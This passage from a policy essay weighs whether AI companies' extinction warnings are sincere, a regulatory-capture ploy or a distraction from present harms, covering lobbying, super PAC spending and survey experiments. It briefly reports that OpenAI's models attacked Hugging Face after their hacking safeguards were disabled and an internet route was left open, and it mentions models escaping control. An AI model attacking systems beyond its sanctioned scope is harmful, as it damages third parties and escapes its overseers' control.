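Several weak warnings can add up. Five warnings from separate interested parties, each with a ratio of 1.5, would have nearly the same effect as one from the disinterested expert, but only if the parties reached their views independently. Employees of the same AI company see the same test results, read the same essays and own shares in the same company, so a hundred warnings from them may be only slightly stronger evidence than a handful.

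Nobody knows the actual ratios for AI companies. They have a reason to warn if they want to look powerful and a reason not to if they want governments to leave them alone. The discount also applies to people who profit from denying the danger. Huang sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down, so his reassurance should not change anyone's mind much either.

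## Are the warnings a way of shaping regulation?

AI companies might also gain from frightening people if governments respond with rules that suit them. Critics make two such charges, often without distinguishing them. One is that companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules that ought to restrain it. The other is that companies talk about distant dangers so that governments postpone regulating their current products.

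Suppose a law required safety tests costing $20 million for every new model. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of it on the tests, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank would have to give up or sell itself. A company hoping for regulatory capture therefore wants a demanding law soon, without exemptions for small firms. One hoping for postponement wants to avoid any binding law for as long as possible, so it would make voluntary promises about future systems and resist rules on discrimination, deepfakes or copyright. A company could pursue both aims through different laws, but its support for a particular bill can't be evidence of both.

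Regulatory capture is also hard to distinguish from sincerity, because people who believe their technology could kill everyone would ask for strict rules too. Looking at whom a proposal exempts and what it would cost the company proposing it helps to tell the two apart.

### The comparison with tobacco

Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, states the postponement charge most fully in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of fighting the findings directly, and other industries later copied them.

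Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives are doing something new by drawing attention to future catastrophes, which makes present harms look small and the companies look like the only ones able to control the technology. In early 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

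Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal papers. Nobody has produced similar papers from an AI company, and Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting. He infers their motive mostly from the timing. But his first example is the March 2023 call for a pause, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign.

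If the warnings were a diversion, they failed at first. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 with rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and negotiators had added duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission did not propose delaying and loosening parts of the Act until November 2025, and it cited competitiveness rather than extinction risk.

The tobacco comparison works better for Meta, which does not issue these warnings and whose chief executive has dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Kayser-Bril notes that when Meta and YouTube defended themselves in court in March 2026 against claims that their products are addictive, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak. Cigarette makers used almost the same method.

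### David Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held the company chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was replying to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks thinks fear leads to strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and that these rules eliminate start-ups and open-source developers.

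Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* in The Decoder. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety procedures. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

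The exemption is a good answer to Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants to destroy small companies, because SB 53 spares them while binding Anthropic and its largest rivals. The point about customers is weaker, because it applies to start-ups that build apps on Claude but not to those that compete with Anthropic by training their own models.

Sacks could make a better case from what Amodei asked for in July 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that he wanted a crackdown on distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. Anthropic had just accused the Chinese company Alibaba of doing this to Claude on a huge scale. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's business whether or not it made anyone safer.

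Amodei also wanted mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, including open ones that anyone can download. This could heavily burden companies that give their models away. But a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so someone worried about catastrophe would also want it tested before release. Amodei again exempted less capable models made by start-ups and universities. The July proposals give some support to the charge of regulatory capture, mostly on distillation and mostly as a move against large foreign rivals, who are not the victims Sacks describes.

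Fortune also reports a complaint that Amodei's warnings have turned the public against AI, encouraged opposition to data centres and made business difficult for AI companies. If that is right, Anthropic is seriously harming its own business for whatever advantage it hopes to gain from regulation.

### How the companies treated actual laws

Two measures make it possible to compare the companies. The first, SB 1047, was a 2024 California bill that would have required anyone spending more than $100 million to train a model to take precautions against catastrophe, including building in a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The second is the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act and has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

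| Company | Has a leader warned of extinction? | SB 1047 | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | yes | asked for weaker terms, then gave cautious support | signed |
| OpenAI | yes | opposed it | signed |
| Google | yes, the head of DeepMind | opposed it | signed |
| xAI | yes, Elon Musk | Musk supported it | signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | no | opposed it | refused to sign |

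Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that warns and also seeks rules. It asked California's legislators to change SB 1047 to limit the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred, which disappointed many of the bill's supporters. Amodei defended this in a post on X on 7 December 2026, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026) reproduces in full in Chinese. He says he believed the governor would veto any bill that every large AI company opposed, so he drafted alternative versions and tried to persuade the other companies to soften their opposition, but they refused. He also says he read economic theory to see whether the charge of regulatory capture made sense for AI, and decided that it made almost none. He is not an impartial judge, but a company seeking capture would have had little reason to weaken the strictest bill available, and one seeking postponement could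 have joined the opposition.

SB 53, which followed a year later, was much milder. Amodei says its sponsors had to compromise so that at least one other large company would stay neutral. Late amendments also narrowed its protection for whistleblowers, as Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Such a law places little burden on Anthropic, so its support is only modest evidence of sincerity.

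In 2025 Congress considered banning states from regulating AI for ten years, without setting any federal rules. Anthropic opposed the ban. *Silicon Valley is pouring millions into pro-AI PACs to sway midterms* (Bellan, 2025) reports that OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were part of the push for it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

OpenAI has warned of extinction and often opposed binding rules. In May 2023 Altman proposed that the American government license the most powerful models, which is about as close as any company has come to textbook regulatory capture. That same month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark within days. He signed the extinction statement less than a week after the threat. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a company released a model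 would be disastrous.

The postponement charge therefore describes OpenAI's conduct fairly well. It is less clear that the warnings helped OpenAI delay regulation. When it opposed SB 1047, it argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. A company using fear of extinction to delay regulation would probably mention extinction when asking for the delay. The warnings may have made OpenAI look responsible while it lobbied, but that is harder to show than the lobbying itself.

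Google's record is similar. According to the Brennan Center, it gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration while asking for exemptions that would let it train AI on copyrighted material. xAI comes closest to the pattern Kayser-Bril describes. It accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks in Europe's code and called the copyright rules overreach. That is one decision about a voluntary code, though, and Musk had supported SB 1047 when almost every other AI company fought it.

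### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court.

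Safety advocates were furious. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. The legal specialist Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer and its users, but would not have to consider the harm of releasing it.

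If an evaluator found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but that the work would take a year, officials would have to convince a judge that this danger was "imminent". If they failed, they could not turn to state authorities, because the draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

The draft would have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In his December post, Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in passing the country's strongest AI law, in Illinois. If he means SB 315, Anthropic was circulating a draft that would have overridden a law he says it helped pass.

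Neither charge explains this draft well. Cheap audits by self-certified evaluators would not keep competitors out. A company trying to postpone rules on present harms would have tried to weaken state laws on child safety and civil rights, but the draft left those alone and weakened controls on the catastrophes Anthropic warns about. Hashim offers a more convincing explanation, that the Trump administration had targeted Anthropic and the company now wanted to limit what officials could do to it. That is an ordinary business interest in weaker regulation, and it counts against Anthropic's claim to put safety first. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and AI systems that carry out AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

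Anthropic's account of the draft changed. At first a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the draft left out things the company wanted. In December Amodei said that it was not meant even as a first draft of a full law, that its override of state laws was too broad, and that he had never read it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but objects that such a draft still becomes a template for what Congress might pass. He is right, and an incomplete draft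 can do lasting damage if it overrides state laws and puts little in their place.

Amodei still defends the role of the courts, arguing that officials with unlimited power to block models may approve them carelessly because nobody makes them explain their decisions, and that having to justify those decisions to a judge makes them more rigorous. This may sometimes happen, but the US Food and Drug Administration can refuse a drug without suing anyone, and people complain far more often that it is too slow than that it is careless. His argument also doesn't explain why the draft would have had the court weigh the harm on only one side.

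He now promises that Anthropic will support mandatory tests and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, waiting periods before companies use AI to build better AI, and a power to block unsafe models. Federal rules would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. Congress and the states will probably consider several AI bills in the coming months, so it should soon be clear whether Anthropic backs a strict one when other companies oppose it.

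### Who gains if politicians dismiss the warnings?

Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists have paid for much of the campaign against AI regulation. The campaign runs mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million by April 2026, Sludge (2026) reported. That month the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Meta put $65 million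 into its own midterm fund and later got $25 million back, Anastasakos (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*.

The campaign for stronger AI safeguards also has money. One group, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First network and that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to it, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Someone who suspects regulatory capture can reasonably point to these gifts, since Anthropic is helping to fund a campaign about its own industry's rules.

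Large totals can mislead because they often combine opponents. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, but that includes Anthropic's money as well as Brockman's. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined election spending of the cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, but about $170 million of that came from crypto. According to Stan's figures, the AI groups on both sides spent $79 million in total.

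Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. The act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Bores had resisted an industry campaign to weaken it, according to Sludge. Anthropic had not been an eager supporter either. In June 2025, Clark complained that the act's fines could endanger smaller companies, which would be an odd concern if Anthropic were trying to eliminate them. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the version the governor signed that December.

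When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Through Leading the Future, OpenAI's president helped fund the spending against Bores, who had co-written a law that OpenAI supported. Leading the Future presumably hoped to discourage other politicians from writing such laws. Bores lost the primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

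The political spending seems not to have worked very well. By the start of October, Brockman had told his staff that he did not plan to make a second $25 million donation, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Leading the Future reported no new donations for July to September (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

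The donors stand to gain if politicians conclude that the extinction warnings are a trick. Politicians would then have less reason to require tests, audits or delays, all of which would cost AI companies and their investors money. Sacks could still be right about Anthropic, but his accusation deserves as much skepticism as Anthropic's warnings.

AlgorithmWatch and other groups that work on present harms also have something to gain, because they compete with work on extinction risk for attention and grants. Their interest is much smaller, and they want the opposite policy. Kayser-Bril calls the warnings a strategy because he wants governments to regulate the AI that companies already sell, while Sacks does so because he thinks the states are regulating too much. A government that took Sacks's advice would probably do less of the regulating that Kayser-Bril wants.

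## Do the warnings draw attention away from present harms?

Extinction warnings could push other problems aside even if nobody intends them to. A newspaper has one front page, a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a research council that funds work on runaway machines has less money left for work on biased software. The distraction reading can therefore hold even if companies aren't deliberately postponing regulation, as long as time and money are limited and extinction warnings outcompete everything else for them.

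Extinction outweighs almost any other harm when people compare risks by expected deaths. There are about eight billion people, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% arrives at 80 million expected deaths. No dispute about hiring software or copyright can match that. Critics can reasonably fear that people who reason this way will never address harms that affect only some of us.

But legislators have to decide what to work on next month, which is different from deciding which problem is biggest. Suppose a month's work would cut the chance of extinction by one ten-thousandth of its present value. If that chance is 1%, the work saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If the chance is one in a million, it saves less than one, and a law against AI-assisted fraud would probably do more good. Which work should come first depends on how likely extinction is and on whether anyone knows how to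 make it less likely.

### Who makes the charge

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in the scientific journal *Nature*, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine makes governments want to have one before their rivals do, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editorial also objected that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that a disaster this large deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

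*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to that year's extinction statement, added that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. The world still had a pandemic, a war that might turn nuclear and a warming climate. If the industry leaders who signed thought that current AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should have shut down their data centres at once. This argument was strong against people who thought the danger was decades away, but it is weaker against Hubinger, whose ten-year window ends in 2036.

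Meredith Whittaker runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. In a 2023 interview with Fast Company, she called Hinton's departure from Google an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who "didn't really show up" when Timnit Gebru and other researchers took real risks to oppose technology companies. Her own warnings are about power and privacy. In November 2025 she used the language of extinction warnings herself, calling AI agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*). An agent that handles someone's affairs needs access to their other apps, and encrypting a message between two phones does little good if software on one of them can read it.

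The science writer Philip Ball thinks that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, but wants urgent laws against AI's existing dangers instead. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who suggests that claims about existential threats may create a "convenient smokescreen" whether or not anyone means them to.

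Ball's best example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which many news reports described as an AI that had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the models a route to the internet. The engineers could have switched them off at any time if they had been paying attention. On this account, a careless company harmed another company, and talk of rogue machines makes it harder to see whom to blame. The public heard plenty about the incident, so the distraction here was in how people understood its cause.

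In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones argues that constant alarms have a different effect, leaving people unable to tell a real catastrophe from publicity for a share sale. He takes seriously the risk that rogue AI could attack infrastructure or build bioweapons, and complains that exaggeration weakens that warning along with the others. Warnings may eventually lose their force, but he also cites 89% public support for regulating AI, so the public doesn't seem to have stopped listening yet.

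### Which present harms?

Critics of the warnings agree more about what the public should ignore than about which present harms deserve its attention. Ball names fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, deepfakes that undermine democracy, and the violation of artists' copyright. Jones also names copyright, along with environmental damage and bias, in which software learns from past human decisions and repeats their prejudices. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, is most concerned about data centres and the use of AI in war. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that even the usual list of immediate harms does not capture what AI may do to poorer countries.

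In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) separates observable risks (job loss, bias and the concentration of power in a few companies) from speculative ones such as a misaligned superintelligence. He argues that focusing on the speculative risks diverts money and policy attention from the observable ones, helps large companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He connects this to surveillance capitalism, Shoshana Zuboff's term for an economy that makes money by recording what people do.

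His main evidence of job loss, however, is an estimate that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk", which is also a forecast. It is less exotic than a forecast of extinction, and people have better ways of checking it, but it means his first category includes both observed and speculative harm.

Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, considers mass unemployment as speculative as extinction, and thinks both ideas distract politicians from a financial bubble. The eight most valuable American companies make up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500, and all of them have bet heavily on AI. Large technology companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, much of it borrowed.

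Scherer's claim that AI agents tend to repeat and amplify errors rather than correct them is now hard to reconcile with a model that found thousands of real flaws in other people's software. But his financial argument doesn't depend on AI failing. Many data centres are financed with loans that fall due within a few years, so a crash could follow if the technology merely pays off later than the lenders expected. El Louadi and Scherer would also judge a politician who spent 2026 preparing for mass unemployment differently. By El Louadi's standards, the politician would be attending to a neglected harm, while by Scherer's they would be falling for hype.

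### The argument as premises

Most people who call the warnings a distraction do so in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote the argument out in full. In slightly simplified form it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing that they should regulate themselves;
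   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - politicians concentrate their bills on AI that does not exist yet.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Each of the four effects involves two factual claims: that it is happening, and that talk of extinction is causing it. Step 2 is also largely factual, because total attention to AI might grow instead of moving from one danger to another. The main value judgement is in the word "distracts", which implies that present harms deserved the attention more.

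Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the premises. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down. AI companies still react when a present harm embarrasses them. In early 2024, for example, Google withdrew an image generator that had produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. OpenAI's whistleblowers also accused it of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted to publicize those risks.

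One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer. Most of the arguments hold up anyway. The evidence that attention to present harms has held steady or grown is weak, though. It comes largely from a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald of Google searches and of funding for AI ethics groups. Attention could have grown even if the warnings drew some of it away. If news stories about AI bias rose from 100 a month to 150, but would have reached 200 without the warnings, then the warnings reduced coverage by 50 stories a month. Detecting such a loss requires comparing people who heard the warnings with similar people who did not.

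### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, made that comparison in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about immediate harms and the third's about benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. The researchers started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

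Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how significant it would be. The February study measured only capability, and the researchers later worried that this measure mixed up likelihood and significance. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read nothing.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in average rating | Adjusted p-value |
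| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
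| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for a few to fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms, and in February they raised it.

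One result looks like distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted p-value just missed the usual threshold. The June study did not reproduce the drop. Its estimate and unadjusted p-value (0.45) imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which includes a small distraction effect but excludes one as large as May's. The studies differed in method, as participants in May rated one statement for each kind of outcome and those in June rated all of them. Even so, the May result is too weak to support much on its own.

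Participants generally considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. Taken literally, the equal ratings are strange, because extinction would kill everyone, including the people now harmed by biased software. Perhaps a ten-point scale is too narrow to show the difference, or perhaps people don't judge risks by expected deaths. Either way, participants did not rank extinction above all other harms.

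Survey participants also don't have to choose between the dangers they rate. They can give both a nine, while an editor who leads with Coxon has to move a story about fraud to page five. Reading five headlines once in a survey is also much less exposure than weeks of television coverage. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) conclude that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

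### What governments did

Britain's AI summit of November 2023 is a fairly clear case of crowding out, since it concentrated on the most extreme risks despite the protest letter from 122 organisations. Swoboda and colleagues reply that climate summits also put global warming ahead of habitat loss. That comparison partly supports the objection, because habitat loss does get less attention at climate summits, and conservationists can accept this because they have their own summits. But the emphasis on extreme risks didn't last. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave much of its programme to work, culture and public-interest uses of AI, and this time the complaints came from people worried about catastrophe.

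In the article that reviewed 81 academic papers, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that catastrophic narratives are already "creating political lock-in effects", which would make any distraction from present harms hard to undo. They mention that von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement, that Yoshua Bengio was appointed to chair a working group on Europe's code of practice, and that a group campaigning about extinction helped to draft California's SB 1047.

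These examples show influence but not lock-in, which means that an early decision makes later ones difficult to change. SB 1047 never became law, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The final European code has a chapter on copyright as well as one on safety. They also say that Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen has paid for a campaign against most of the measures on that agenda.

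Legislatures seem able to handle both catastrophic risks and present harms. In September 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and about two weeks after that a law to protect children from companion chatbots. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in autumn 2025 to have the government evaluate advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control, and within weeks another to ban AI companions for minors. Britain's House of Lords warned policymakers not to let apocalyptic fears distract them from cyberattacks, disinformation and child abuse material. The warnings may still have drawn some attention away from present harms, because nobody knows what these politicians would otherwise have done with their time.

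Bernie Sanders is the critics' favourite example of a legislator who turned from present harms to extinction. In an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast by critics of the industry, the speakers were baffled that he devoted most of an event on AI to doom, though he mentioned data centres and labour. One asked, "What went wrong?" Scherer has a similar complaint, but he also notes that Sanders and Eliezer Yudkowsky both support a moratorium on building data centres, which many people worried about electricity bills also want. Sanders may have talked less about present harms, but his fear of extinction gave him another reason to support a measure against one of them.

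If extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, those harms should get more attention when a government stops worrying about extinction. The United States offers a rough test. President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement as well as dangerous capabilities, and Trump revoked all of it on his first day back in office. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, but he was not arguing for rules on bias instead. The ten-year ban on state regulation that Congress considered would have applied to laws about hiring software as well as laws about catastrophe. This is only modest evidence, because a general dislike of regulation explains it better than anything about extinction, but it suggests that efforts to regulate present harms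 and extinction risk tend to fail together.

British policy, by contrast, gives the distraction reading some support. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, so a public body dropped a present harm to concentrate on graver dangers. But it also set up a team on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child abuse, so the change was more a shift from fairness to security than from present harms to future ones.

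### Money, research and careers

Rich people from the technology industry have paid for much of the campaign to make leading institutions worry about existential risk from AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts their grants and gifts to nonprofits over ten years in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The spending created a pipeline into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Such hiring is a more plausible route to lock-in than a speech by von der Leyen, because an official hired for knowing about runaway AI may stay for twenty years and will tend to notice the problems they were trained to notice.

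It is unclear whether this money would otherwise have funded work on present harms. A donor preoccupied with extinction might have given it to pandemic prevention or spent it on themselves, and researchers studying facial recognition would have received none of it. Governments, however, usually divide a fixed research budget, so public money spent on extinction risk can leave less for present harms. Capable graduates are also scarce, and those who spend their careers on superintelligence are unavailable to work on problems such as discrimination in lending.

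Campaigners also pay to reach the general public. Videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a group that warns about extinction, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. Those viewers might otherwise have watched something about AI and copyright, but they were probably more likely to watch something unrelated to AI.

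Academic journals have published surprisingly little about extinction from AI, given the claim that the subject crowds out others. When Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases in September 2024 for work on AI and existential or catastrophic risk, they found 188 different publications and kept only 81 after screening for relevance. These counts understate the research effort, though, because much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and reports, and a technical paper on controlling AI may not mention extinction.

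### Measures that serve both

People who fear extinction often reply that fixing present problems would help with future ones. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by Brauner and Chan, made this case in TIME in 2023. The later Hugging Face attack is a good example. Ball regards it as negligence, and Coxon cited it as a sign of how AI could kill us. A rule requiring companies to properly isolate a model before testing its hacking ability would satisfy them both.

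The same goes for testing before release. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that American AI companies face less regulation than sandwich shops. A café owner with rats in the kitchen can't open, he said, but a company may sell an "AI girlfriend" to 12-year-olds or try to build superintelligence without asking anyone. Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026) records that he wanted binding safety standards for both and compared them to the trials a drug company must run if its pill might make teenagers suicidal. Tegmark has campaigned about extinction for years, and here he used a present harm as his main example.

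Some critics of the industry have also stopped treating extinction risk and present harms as rivals. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* presents extinction and lesser catastrophes as parts of one case against letting private companies shape the future. AlgorithmWatch, whose head of journalism called the extinction warnings an industry strategy, says it takes long-term risks seriously. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the organization's position, which is to concentrate on holding companies accountable. Whistleblower protection, access for independent auditors and a duty to report serious incidents would help with that, and would be just as useful to someone worried about losing control of AI.

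### Where the agendas compete

Some measures address both present harms and extinction risk, but the two can still compete for limited funding. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias and abuse from training data could be a priority for present harms but do little against an AI system with dangerous aims.

Models that anyone can download cause a sharper disagreement. They let universities and small companies work without a large company's permission, so someone worried about concentrated power has reason to welcome them. But nobody can recall them once they are released, which gives someone worried about catastrophe reason to restrict the most capable ones. Licensing raises the same problem. Inspectors could watch three companies more easily than three hundred, but Whittaker objects to a handful of companies holding the data and computing power.

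Privacy can suffer as well. To stop a customer from using a chatbot to design a pathogen, a company has to monitor what its customers ask, and the more effectively it does this, the more it learns about all its other customers.

Critics of the warnings and people who fear extinction also disagree about when the law should act. Timnit Gebru, interviewed in Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, wants existing laws to hold AI companies liable and regards the companies' calls for new laws as a ploy. Suing a company afterwards is a reasonable remedy for a copied book or a discriminatory loan decision. But people who fear extinction want dangerous systems to need official approval beforehand, which requires a new agency with specialists who understand the most advanced models. Few such people exist, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. For some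 years, assigning them to look for dangerous capabilities would leave fewer to check whether the software that banks and employers already use treats people fairly.

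## How much of the feared outcome is supported by evidence?

The anticipation reading is about the far more capable systems that AI companies are trying to build. Hardly anyone who defends the extinction warnings thinks that today's chatbots could kill everyone. On this reading, minor incidents with present systems are early evidence of a much larger danger, and anyone who insists on conclusive proof would have to wait for the catastrophe itself.

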